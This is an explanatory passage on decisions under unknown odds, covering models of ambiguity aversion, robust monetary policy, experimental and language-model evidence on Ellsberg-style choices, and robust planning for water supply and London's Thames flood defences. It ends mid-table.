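Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chances under the benchmark, and λ is 5. The sum is 0.5 × e^(−2) + 0.5, or about 0.568. Its logarithm is −0.566, and multiplying it by −λ gives the gamble a value of about 2.83, compared with an expected payoff of 5. The minimising distribution gives the 10 a probability of only 0.12. The expected payoff at that probability is 1.19, and the penalty for moving so far from the benchmark adds 1.64. When λ is 20, the minimising probability is 0.38 and the gamble is worth 4.38.

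This model doesn't by itself explain Ellsberg's choices. If the benchmark gives each colour a probability of 1/3, bets I and II have the same value, because the formula uses only the benchmark's chance of winning, whether or not the odds are known.

### When none of the models is right

A chooser can fix this by allowing several benchmarks. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish two kinds of model. Structured models have a scientific or economic rationale. Unstructured models have none, and serve only to test what happens if every structured model is somewhat wrong. An act's value is its multiplier value under the least favourable structured model:

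V(f) = min over Q in the structured set of [ −λ × log Σ Q(s) × e^(−u(f(s))/λ) ]

This also gives Ellsberg's choices if the structured set contains every composition of the urn. It distinguishes not knowing which model is right from suspecting that none of them is. Suppose a planner's structured models put the chance of winning a gamble that pays 10 or 0 anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Under maxmin the gamble is worth 5, so she prefers it to a guaranteed 4. With λ at 5 it is worth 2.83, so she takes the 4, even though the gamble's expected value is at least 5 under every one of her models.

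Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their theory, only a maxmin chooser, whom they call neutral towards misspecification, always follows her structured models when they agree. Maxmin therefore looks less cautious than its reputation suggests, because it assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the credal set. If a quadratic penalty replaces entropy, the value of an act whose payoffs don't vary too much is the lowest value of its mean minus its variance/(2λ) across the structured models. For the even gamble with λ at 10, that is 5 − 25/20 = 3.75. Mean minus a multiple of variance is also a standard way to score investments, but here the variance term reflects distrust of the model.

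### A game against a malign nature

Engineers designed robust control to keep machines stable when the equations describing them are slightly wrong. In Hansen and Sargent's economic version, a policymaker chooses a rule, and an imaginary opponent, often called evil nature, then chooses how the economy departs from the policymaker's benchmark model. The opponent tries to do as much harm as possible but is penalized by λ for each unit of relative entropy between the altered model and the benchmark. The opponent is a device for finding the rule's weak points, and the policymaker doesn't believe the economy is hostile.

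*Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) illustrates the worst-case idea with a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile into a forest from a straight road, falls asleep, and wakes up not knowing which way the road lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then following the circle centred on the starting point will always reach the road, but may take 1 + 2π, or about 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40 miles. Many mathematicians accept this path as the solution, and finding it requires no probabilities. But the hiker knows every possible position of the road, since it must touch the circle. A central bank doesn't know the full set of possibilities it faces, and its worst-case answer depends on the benchmark and on λ.

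Economists can choose λ using detection-error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician with the available data would mistake the opponent's model for the benchmark or the reverse. In the even gamble, λ = 5 leads the opponent to cut the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.12. A statistician who has ten past draws and picks whichever of the two figures fits better will be wrong about 8% of the time. With fifty draws, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, so 0.12 is no longer a serious possibility. With λ = 20, the opponent cuts the chance only to 0.38, and the statistician is still wrong about 19% of the time after fifty draws. A larger λ therefore limits the opponent to models the data can't rule out. But the test relies on past data, so it offers little protection if the economy is about to change.

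### Should an unsure central bank do less?

Central banks usually move interest rates less than the optimal rules in economists' models recommend. William Brainard offered a possible reason in 1967. Suppose a shock x pushes inflation off target, and a response r pushes it back by k × r. If the bank knows that the multiplier k is 1, it should choose r = x. Brainard assumed that the bank knows only the mean m and standard deviation s of k, and wants to minimise the expected squared miss. The best response is

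r = m × x / (m² + s²)

If k has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best response r to a shock of 1 is 0.8. The expected squared miss is (1 − r)² + 0.25r², which is 0.25 at r = 1 and 0.20 at r = 0.8. A stronger response magnifies the effect of uncertainty about k, so it is better to fall a little short on average. Economists call this the attenuation principle. It applies to uncertainty about the effect of policy. In Brainard's model, uncertainty about a separate disturbance that the bank cannot influence does not change the response.

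Now suppose the bank knows only that k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and wants to minimise its worst miss. At r = 1 the worst miss is 0.5, which occurs if k is either 0.5 or 1.5. At r = 0.8 the worst miss is 0.6, because the response is too weak if k is 0.5. The bank should therefore choose r = 1, and the attenuation disappears.

This result depends on the range being symmetric around 1. If k lies between positive limits a and b, the worst-case response is 2/(a + b). A range from 0.5 to 2 gives 0.8, and a range from 0.25 to 1.5 gives 1.14. If k might be negative, so that the policy could push inflation the wrong way, the worst-case response is to do nothing, which is far more cautious than Brainard's formula.

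Early applications of robust control to monetary policy mostly found that a central bank worried that its model is wrong should respond more strongly to shocks than a confident one. For example, suppose a bank wants to offset a shock but dislikes moving interest rates. It minimises (z − r)² + r², where z is the size of the shock and r is the bank's response. If the bank knows that z is 1, it chooses r = 0.5, offsetting half of the shock. If z could be anything from 0.75 to 1.25, the worst case is 1.25, because the bank offsets only part of the shock and a larger one leaves more in place. A bank that prepares for the worst case therefore chooses r = 0.625.

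Barlevy argues that this aggressiveness comes from the models used in the early studies, not from robustness itself. He shows that robust control can also favour attenuation, for much the same reasons as in Brainard's model. *Monetary Policy Attenuation as Robust Response to Misspecified Dynamics in a Forward Looking Model* uses an estimated model of the American economy in which people's expectations matter, and finds that the rules that guard against the worst case are less aggressive. Even when probabilities are known, uncertainty about how long inflation persists can make a stronger response optimal.

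When researchers allowed for uncertainty about the lags in a small model of the American economy, the robust interest-rate rule reacted cautiously to inflation but aggressively to the gap between actual and potential output. To apply robustness to interest rates, a central bank therefore has to decide which parts of its model it distrusts, and whether doing too much or too little would hurt more if the model were wrong.

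### Machina's urn

The bets that shaped these theories have only two possible payoffs. The economist Mark Machina (2009) showed that many of the theories fail when bets have three. In one of his examples, an urn holds 100 balls. Fifty are numbered 1 or 2 and fifty are numbered 3 or 4, but the chooser doesn't know the split within either group. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

| Act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
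|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| K | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| M | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

J and M are mirror images, and so are K and L. The chooser knows the same about both halves of the urn, so if she prefers K to J, she should prefer L to M. Choquet expected utility rules this out. J and K both pay at least 4 on balls 1 to 3, so the choice between them depends only on whether ball 2 or ball 3 has more weight. The choice between L and M depends on the same comparison. Preferring K to J requires more weight on ball 3, and preferring L to M requires more weight on ball 2, so she must be indifferent both times. Yet she could reasonably prefer either J or K, because K pays a certain 4 if the ball comes from the first half and either 8 or 0 if it comes from the second, while J's payoff is uncertain in both halves but varies less within each.

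Under maxmin, a person can prefer J to K but not K to J. Let the utilities of 0, 4 and 8 be 0, 1 and 1 + d, with d above zero. The expected utility of K is 1/2 + (1 + d)p₃, and that of J is 1/2 + p₃ + d × p₂. By symmetry, p₂ and p₃ have the same lowest value, so J's lowest expected utility is never below K's.

*Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (2011) shows that Machina's 2009 examples also contradict alpha-maxmin, the smooth model and variational preferences. But in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples* (2015), Dillenberger and Segal found that a model Segal published in 1987 can accommodate all of Machina's examples. In that model, people treat an unknown urn as a lottery over known urns and don't multiply the probabilities of the two stages together. Most real choices have more than two outcomes, so a theory that fits only Ellsberg's bets is a doubtful guide to investment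 or insurance.

### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein criticised the literature more broadly in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the article they published as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They think that a theory of rational choice has to work when people learn new information, and that theories of ambiguity aversion don't.

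Suppose Ellsberg's bets pay 10, and the chooser will learn whether the ball is yellow before she picks a colour. Yellow pays 10 whatever she picks. Under maxmin she plans to pick blue, because this amounts to bet IV, worth 6.67, while picking red amounts to bet III, worth 3.33. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. After she updates every distribution in the credal set, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1 and that of blue is between 0 and 2/3. The lowest expected payoff is now 3.33 for red and 0 for blue, so she switches to red and ends up with bet III. If she paid a small fee for the chance to pick blue, she is worse off, whatever the ball's colour, than if she had taken bet III for free. A chooser who foresees the switch would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow, as with White's coin.

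She could stick to her plan instead, but that is odd in another way. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless she invests 3 beforehand. Investing and then picking blue is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. Without investing, her best plan is to pick red, which is worth 3.33. So she invests, and if the ball is not yellow she picks blue. Had the investment cost 4, she would have kept her money and picked red. In both cases she faces the same choice between red and blue with the same information, and the only difference is money already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this the sunk-cost fallacy. The label is a little harsh, because she is responding to the payoff on yellow, which made blue part of a hedge, but it is hard to see why that payoff should still matter once yellow is ruled out.

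A third repair is to change how she updates. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed that people drop the distributions that would lead them to abandon their plan. The investor would have to discard every distribution that gives blue a probability below 1/6, while someone who had not invested could keep them. Two people with the same initial beliefs and the same news would then hold different beliefs about the urn.

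Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoided these conflicts in 2003 by restricting maxmin to credal sets that they call rectangular. A set is rectangular if, for any two distributions in it, it also contains the distribution that combines the first's probabilities for each possible piece of news with the second's probabilities after that news. People who use maxmin with a rectangular set and update every distribution in it never want to abandon their plans.

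Ellsberg's urn fails the test if the news is whether the ball is yellow. The first distribution might have no blue balls, which makes the chance of "not yellow" 1/3. The second might have no yellow balls, which makes the chance of red 1/3 once yellow is ruled out. Combining them gives red a probability of 1/9, although the chooser knows that it is 1/3. Adding all such combinations makes the set rectangular, but the probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1. The lower expectation of bet IV, which pays unless the ball is red, falls to 0, while that of bet III stays at 1/3 of the prize. The chooser now prefers III to IV, so the theory no longer produces the pattern it was meant to explain.

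The condition holds without any such change if the news is only whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't exclude ordinary news just because it causes trouble. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the odd results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The dispute doesn't apply to Bewley's theory, since its preferences are incomplete.

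### Is the caution a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also doubt that economists need new preferences to explain Ellsberg's choices. They think people bring their usual suspicion of offered bets into a laboratory where nobody can rig the urn. The formulas fit this account, because under mild conditions any ambiguity-averse preference looks like that of a player facing an opponent who sets the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that, in Yoram Halevy's experiments, nearly everyone who correctly combined known probabilities was indifferent to ambiguity.

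The two accounts lead to different advice. An investor who avoids an unfamiliar market is acting on her preferences if ambiguity aversion is a taste, but if it is a misplaced habit, she should ask who is on the other side of the trade. The economist Richard Zeckhauser suggests that investors are often too cautious when neither side knows the odds, and not cautious enough when the seller knows more. Maxmin treats these two cases alike if her credal set is the same in both.

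## Do people and language models avoid unknown odds?

Ellsberg informally asked colleagues and acquaintances how they would bet, with no money at stake, and reported the most common answers. Economists and psychologists have since run hundreds of experiments, many of them with a simpler design that Ellsberg also proposed. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Participants win a prize if they correctly guess the colour of the ball they draw, and most would rather draw from the urn with known odds. Colin Camerer and Martin Weber treated this preference as well established in their 1992 review. *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a later review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, found mixed evidence on what strengthens or weakens the preference, what causes it, and how it relates to behaviour outside the laboratory.

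### Losses and long shots

Ellsberg suspected that people avoid unknown odds mainly when they have a moderate chance of a gain. Suppose a bag holds 100 chips in up to ten colours, and you win if you draw the colour you picked. The alternative is a bag with exactly 10 winning chips. The unknown bag might have 40 winning chips and can't have fewer than none, so you might well prefer it. Later experiments suggested a four-fold pattern:

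| | Moderate chance | Low chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | avoid ambiguity | seek ambiguity |
| Losses | seek ambiguity | avoid ambiguity |

A common explanation for the right-hand column is that people treat vague chances as closer to even than they are. An unknown chance of about 10% then feels larger than a known 10%, which makes it attractive for a gain and worrying for a loss. This doesn't explain why people would seek ambiguity about losses at even odds.

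*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested the whole pattern with one design and more than 500 participants. Each participant faced one of seven versions, which covered gains, losses and mixtures of the two at chances of 50% or 10%. Everyone started with €20 and could win or lose up to that amount. They chose a winning colour before they knew what the task was, and then chose between a bag with a known number of winning chips and a bag whose contents not even the experimenters knew. Nine further choices measured the strength of the preference. For example, someone who prefers the unknown two-colour bag to a known 40% chance, but not to a known 45% chance, values it about the same as a known 42.5% chance.

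Participants avoided ambiguity in the classic case, a moderate chance of a gain. In the other versions they were mostly neutral or ambiguity-seeking, so the predicted aversion to ambiguity about unlikely losses did not appear. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* points out that economists often assume ambiguity aversion in models of insurance and climate policy, which mostly involve losses and rare events.

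The result also bears on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that people are suspicious of bets that strangers offer. Someone who suspects the experimenter has rigged the bag should avoid it whether they stand to win money or lose it. But the losses came out of money that participants had just received, and people may react differently when they could lose their own savings.

Other evidence on losses is mixed. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) describes two experiments on investment returns in which 59% and 65% of participants chose the ambiguous option when they faced losses. But in 2016, Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues found that describing bets as losses instead of gains did not make people neutral or ambiguity seeking. *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* cites several papers that confirm Ellsberg's conjecture for unlikely events, at likelihoods between 10% and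 30%, and one that found people like bets on such events less after experiencing them.

### How much of the aversion is a mistake?

Some researchers find little aversion to unknown odds, even for gains. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let participants bet on known or unknown odds and choose the events themselves. A large majority were neutral, many others made choices that fitted no coherent attitude, and only a few were averse. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) adjusted the known odds until participants were indifferent between the known and unknown bets. They found that the assumption that people treat the unknown colours as equally likely predicted choices better than any rival theory they tested, and that ambiguity aversion was a secondary effect.

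The way researchers pay people may hide some of the aversion to unknown odds. Most pay for one answer, picked at random at the end. Suppose you bet on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black in another, and a coin decides which question counts. As with Raiffa's coin, you then win with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. Someone who dislikes unknown odds could therefore choose the unknown urn twice and look neutral. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 study tested this and found that paying for one random answer roughly halves the measured aversion, and that about half of ambiguity-averse participants combine the questions in this way.

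In 2007, Yoram Halevy tested whether the aversion to unknown odds comes from mishandling probabilities. He used four urns: one with known contents, one with unknown contents, and two whose contents depended on a lottery with known odds. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities correctly should value the known urn and the two lottery urns equally. Nearly everyone who valued those three equally also valued the unknown urn the same, which suggests that attitudes to unknown odds and to lotteries over urns have a common source. Al-Najjar and Weinstein relied on this result. But no single theory accounted for everyone's choices.

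*Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which an intervention designed to reduce aversion to compound lotteries left ambiguity aversion unchanged. This is evidence against the view that people avoid unknown odds only because they fail to multiply probabilities. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found that participants did not fully understand the problem they faced, as the mistake theory predicts. But when the experimenters explained it further, choices moved towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models. This counts against the idea that the aversion disappears once people understand the bets, although some participants may have taken the explanation as a hint.

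### Stock markets, strangers and countries

Urns are convenient because the colours are symmetric, so a neutral person should treat them as equally likely. With a real event such as a rise in share prices, researchers don't know what probability the participant assigns to it. Someone who declines to bet on a rise may dislike ambiguity or may expect prices to fall.

Aurélien Baillon and colleagues published a way around this in 2018. They divide the possibilities into three events, for example that an index falls, stays about level or rises. For each event, and for each pair of events, they find the known chance of winning that the participant considers as good as a bet on it. Let S be the average of these chances for the three single events, and P the average for the three pairs. If the participant is neutral, S is 1/3 and P is 2/3 whatever she believes, because her three probabilities add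 up to 1. Two indices measure how far she departs from this:

ambiguity aversion = 1 − S − P

insensitivity to likelihood = 1 − 3 × (P − S)

For example, if S is 0.35 and P is 0.55, her aversion is 0.10 and her insensitivity is 0.40. She overvalues the less likely single events and undervalues the more likely pairs, a tendency that may explain why people like long shots.

*Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* also separates attitudes from beliefs. It asked a representative sample of investors paid questions about a familiar company's shares, a local share index, a foreign index and a cryptocurrency. Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse to it about the others. This suggests that ambiguity aversion is a trait of the person and not just a reaction to a particular market, but it doesn't show that the aversion determines what people buy. A pilot with 43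 participants in *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) instead tested whether people would hedge by splitting a bet between an event and its opposite. Many treated both the stock market and a stranger's choice in a game as ambiguous, and the stranger's choice more so.

In l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues' *Off the charts* (2018), almost 3,000 students from 30 countries answered questions about known and unknown odds. They were ambiguity averse about gains in every country and much less averse about losses. Ambiguity seeking was rare, so these results fit the four-fold pattern less well than those of Kocher and colleagues. The students' attitudes varied widely, and the researchers could not explain why.

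### Testing all the axioms at once

Most of these experiments test a theory with a few choices between two options. Dembo and colleagues instead measure how well each theory fits all of a person's choices. They use data from an experiment that Kariv and others published in 2014, in which 154 participants each made 50 choices. In each round, a participant divided a budget among three accounts, each of which paid off in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. The prices of the accounts changed from round to round. For comparison, 168 other participants did the same task knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3.

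Ellsberg's pattern can appear in this task too. Suppose the known account has a middling price, one unknown account is cheaper and the other is more expensive. An expected-utility maximiser who buys more of the known account than of either unknown one must think the cheap one is less than 1/3 likely. If the two unknown accounts then swap prices and she makes the same choice, she must also think the other one is less than 1/3 likely. But the two probabilities add up to 2/3, so they cannot both be below 1/3.

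Real choices rarely fit a theory perfectly, so the researchers score how closely they fit. Suppose someone chooses portfolio X when Y would have cost 95% of her budget, and later chooses Y when X would have cost 90% of it. These choices contradict each other. Cutting her budgets by 5% is just enough to remove the contradiction, so her score is 0.95. The researchers calculate similar scores for several theories, and a theory can never score higher than a more general one that includes it.

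The two groups followed expected utility about equally well, and their scores did not differ significantly for either expected utility or basic consistency. The typical participant wasted 3.6% of the budget through inconsistent choices when some odds were unknown and 3.2% when all were known. Of the 154 participants in the unknown-odds group, only 20 were perfectly consistent, and none fitted expected utility exactly.

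Even so, theories with more than one distribution fitted the unknown-odds group better. The table gives the share of that group that scored above 0.9 under each theory.

| Theory | Share scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Any consistent rule that treats all three states as equally likely | 44.8% |
| Any consistent rule that treats the two unknown states alike and respects the known odds | 68.2% |

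The last row shows the best fit that any of the credal-set theories the researchers considered could achieve. A looser theory always fits at least as well as a stricter one, so they compared the improvement with that of simulated participants who made random errors, and found that it was larger for the real participants. A more direct check would apply the same loose test to the group with known odds, where ambiguity could not explain any improvement.

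The aversion this method detects is mild. In the alpha-maxmin model, a value of 0.5 means neutrality, and the best-fitting values are mostly just above it, with nearly all below 0.65. At 0.55, a person acts as if the worse of the two unknown states had a probability of 0.37 and the better one 0.30, instead of 0.33 each. A few people were much more averse. One kept almost equal amounts in the two unknown accounts in nearly every round and scored 0.66 under expected utility but 0.85 under alpha-maxmin. Alpha-maxmin fitted 66 participants better, a model with equal probabilities but without expected utility fitted 69 better, and 19 tied. Assuming that everyone has the same ambiguity-averse preferences would therefore misdescribe a large part of the group.

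### Language models at the urn

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, put the same questions to large language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. When offered a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and a gamble with unknown odds but the same expected value, most of the models chose the known odds almost every time. One version of Olmo3 instead chose according to the order of the options. When all the odds were known, a small Qwen3 model that wrote out its reasoning before answering chose almost exactly by expected value.

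This combination differs from the human pattern, where aversion is milder and varies between people. One possible reason is that a model that calculates expected values cannot do so when the odds are missing. Another is that Ellsberg's question and its usual answer appear in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce the answer from its training data. People who feel sad avoid ambiguity less, but the effect of sadness on Qwen3 depended on how the researchers induced it. Prompting the model to act sad slightly raised its aversion, while altering its internal activity to represent sadness lowered its aversion.

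In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models six questions about preferences, including Ellsberg's. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 answered one of the six as most people do, Claude 3 Haiku three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus four. On ten questions about beliefs, the more advanced models gave less human-like and more correct answers. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers only slightly more rational. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to current systems.

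Rewording the odds can change a model's choices. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, 35 pairs of lotteries and sampled each choice 256 times. They also found the probability that each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "likely" or "doubtful". If a model picks a stated 60% chance over "likely" 40% of the time, and a stated 70% chance 70% of the time, it treats "likely" as about 63%. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the lotteries with matching phrases, the models' choices changed, and so did their fitted sensitivity to losses and to probabilities. Smaller models changed most. The researchers had prevented the models from calculating expected values, so the results may overstate how unstable a model is when it is free to calculate.

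An alternative to looking for particular biases is to estimate how closely a model's choices follow expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assumes that the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = e^(s × EU(i)) / Σ e^(s × EU(j))

where the sum covers every option j and s measures sensitivity to expected utility. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the model chooses the better one 50% of the time when s is 0, 73% when s is 10, and 99% when s is 50. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to use this method, which is useful for tasks such as sorting insurance claims.

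Helzner tried this method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns, and varied the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. Changing this setting had a detectable effect on s in two of the four combinations of model and task. He does not offer the method as a test of ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the chooser has precise probabilities. An agent that systematically avoided unknown odds could therefore look merely erratic.

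### From answers to actions

A model has nothing to win or lose when it answers a question about an urn, and even its answers about its own attitudes can conflict. In *Rationality Check!* (2025), models expressed much more concern than people about many kinds of risk, but were often less cautious than people when asked about taking those risks. Researchers also can't infer a model's attitude to unknown odds from how it handles known ones. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that most models' fitted attitudes to known risks were comparable to people's, whereas the Qwen3 model that closely followed expected value still avoided the unknown urn.

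Tasks with repeated bets are closer to real decisions than single questions are. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a gambling task with stated odds in which people raised and lowered their bets as the odds changed. Claude consistently bet more than 60% of its points, and Gemini usually bet less than 30%. The models adjusted little to the odds, which a single answer would not have shown.

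Some AI agents place orders or run commands by producing text, so an experiment with the same prompts and tools is direct evidence of what they will do. An urn question is much weaker evidence because it states that the odds are unknown, while an agent at work usually has to notice this itself. A better test would require the agent to estimate the odds from incomplete records. It would also vary the order and wording of the options and measure how much expected value the agent gives up to avoid the poorly documented ones.

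## How do planners act when experts cannot agree on the odds?

Water companies, flood agencies and energy ministries make plans that last for decades, and the people involved often disagree about the climate, the economy and whose forecasts to believe. The traditional approach is to agree on a best forecast and then choose the plan that would do best if that forecast came true. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". It works well when the forecasts are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, they argue, people either fight over the forecasts and never get to the plans, or adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

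In robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, planners start with a plan, look for the conditions under which it would fail, and then try to change it so that it succeeds under more of them. They call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

### Running a plan through many futures

The method has four steps:

1. Planners and the people affected by the decision agree on their goals, list the uncertain factors, and name the plans they are considering.
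2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. A future is one combination of assumptions, such as 8% less rain, slow population growth and expensive imported water.
3. The analysts find the futures in which a plan misses its goals, and describe them with a few simple conditions.
4. Everyone compares the plans, changes one or adds another, and repeats the earlier steps until they settle on a plan.

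The second step is called exploratory modelling. Jan Kwakkel, a policy analyst at Delft University of Technology, explains in the DMDU Society's *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) that a single model run is a what-if experiment, not a prediction. The model therefore has to be right about what happens to the water supply if rainfall drops by 8%, but it doesn't have to forecast rainfall.

The third step is scenario discovery. Analysts usually leave the search to an algorithm called PRIM, which starts with a box that contains every simulated future. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport planners, the algorithm tries cutting a slice off the high or low end of each factor, keeps the cut that most improves the box, and repeats. The aim is a box in which most of the futures are failures. The result might be "rainfall drops by at least 10% and demand grows by at least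 20%". Two measures describe how good a box is:

- Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

For example, the EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses 882 simulated futures, 89 of which are of interest. The algorithm's first box contains 45 futures, all of interest, so its density is 1. Its coverage is only 45/89, or about 0.51, so almost half of the futures of interest are outside it. The box also restricts six factors, which is a lot to explain at a public meeting.

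Suppose that dropping three of the six restrictions gave a box of 100 futures, 70 of them of interest. Coverage would rise to 0.79 and density would fall to 0.70, so neither box would be better on both measures. Lempert's slides for Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) add interpretability as a third measure, and the user chooses among several boxes that balance the three differently.

### A water plan in California

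The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a part of Southern California that was changing quickly from farmland to city. In 2005 it planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency reconsider it.

RAND's analysts built a computer model of the region's water supply and varied six uncertain factors concerning the future climate, the cost of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology, and whether the agency would meet its groundwater and recycling goals. They simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

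Lempert and colleagues report that high costs required three conditions together:

- precipitation drops by 10% or more;
- the amount of precipitation that soaks into the region's aquifers drops by 3% or more;
- climate change affects imported water more than expected.

If any one of the three is missing, the plan should do fairly well. The agency's managers then asked which actions they had to take immediately and which could wait. To find out, the analysts compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, in which the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap grew too large.

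| Plan | Futures, out of 200, in which costs are too high |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, fixed | about 120 |
| 2005 plan, with five-yearly checks | about 30 |
| Five-yearly checks, plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water now | 25 |
| Fixed plan with every proposed improvement now | very few |

The agency chose the third plan. It had no good cost figures for the improvements, so it weighed the number of failures against how hard each plan would be to carry out. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis helped build support for the plan even among ratepayers who doubted climate change. That is plausible, because people could agree that the old plan was vulnerable to a drier climate without accepting a climate forecast.

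Most of the improvement, from 120 failures to 30, came from the promise to check and respond. The early investment in recycling and storage removed only about five more. The result therefore depends on the model's assumption that the agency will notice the gap and act every time.

### Which plan is most robust?

The agency counted the futures in which a plan failed. Planners also use other measures of robustness, which can rank the same plans differently. Suppose a town is comparing three plans. The table shows the percentage of the town's water demand that each plan would meet in five futures, from the wettest to the driest.

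| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst | Average | Largest regret | Futures at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 70 | 70 | 93.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Desalination | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Mixture | 100 | 97 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 82 | 93.4 | 8 | 2 |

The reservoir meets the 95% target in the most futures, desalination has the best worst case, and the mixture has the smallest maximum regret and, by a small margin, the best average. But if the town needs only 90%, desalination succeeds in all five futures and the other two plans succeed in four each.

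The town cannot calculate which measure to use, because the measures reflect different concerns. A town that can buy emergency water in a bad year has reason to count the futures in which it meets its target, while one with no other source should worry more about the 70%. Planners who use robust decision making often treat the choice of measure as part of framing the problem, and checking whether a plan does well on more than one measure is sensible.

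### Routes instead of a single plan

The Californian agency decided in advance to review its plan, but robust decision making offers little guidance on how one measure should follow another. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, say that another method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, provides this guidance. That method is the basis of the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's long-term plan for flood protection and fresh water.

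Planners first ask when each measure would stop meeting their goals. They call this its tipping point, which depends more on conditions, such as sea level, than on the date. They then map the routes from one measure to the next. The table shows an example from *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* that covers 100 years.

| Measure | When it stops sufficing | Possible next steps |
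|---|---|---|
| Current policy | after 4 years | A, B, C or D |
| A | not within 100 years | |
| B | within about 5 years | A, C or D |
| C | only in scenario X | A, B or D |
| D | not within 100 years | |

If A and D are expensive and C is cheap, planners could start with C, watch for signs of scenario X, and pay for A or D only if those signs appeared. The map also helps them notice dead ends. For instance, if C used up the land that A requires, they could not switch from C to A later.

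Signposts are the trends that planners watch, and a trigger is the value at which they switch. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because building takes time. Suppose a flood wall becomes inadequate once the sea has risen 50 cm, a replacement takes 15 years to build, and the sea is rising 1 cm a year. Planners should start building when the rise reaches 35 cm. If the rise then speeds up to 1.5 cm a year, the last 15 cm takes only ten years, and the old wall is inadequate for five years before its replacement is ready.

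### The Thames Barrier

One of the best-known plans of this kind is London's Thames Estuary 2100, which the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published in 2012. The plan benefits 1.42 million people. The agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes the plan as a series of possible pathways with a framework for switching between them. The agency monitors sea level, the condition of the defences, the number of homes and other indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

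The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that can close off the river against high tides. According to the Environment Agency's guidance on the barrier, if the gates close too often, engineers can't maintain them properly and the gates become less reliable. *Before the flood*, a newspaper article reposted on e-mc2.gr, gives the agency's limit as 50 closures a year, and counts four closures in the 1980s and 35 in the 1990s. Rising seas make closures more frequent. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open for more tides, which would postpone the barrier's tipping point.

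The first full review brought two deadlines forward, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
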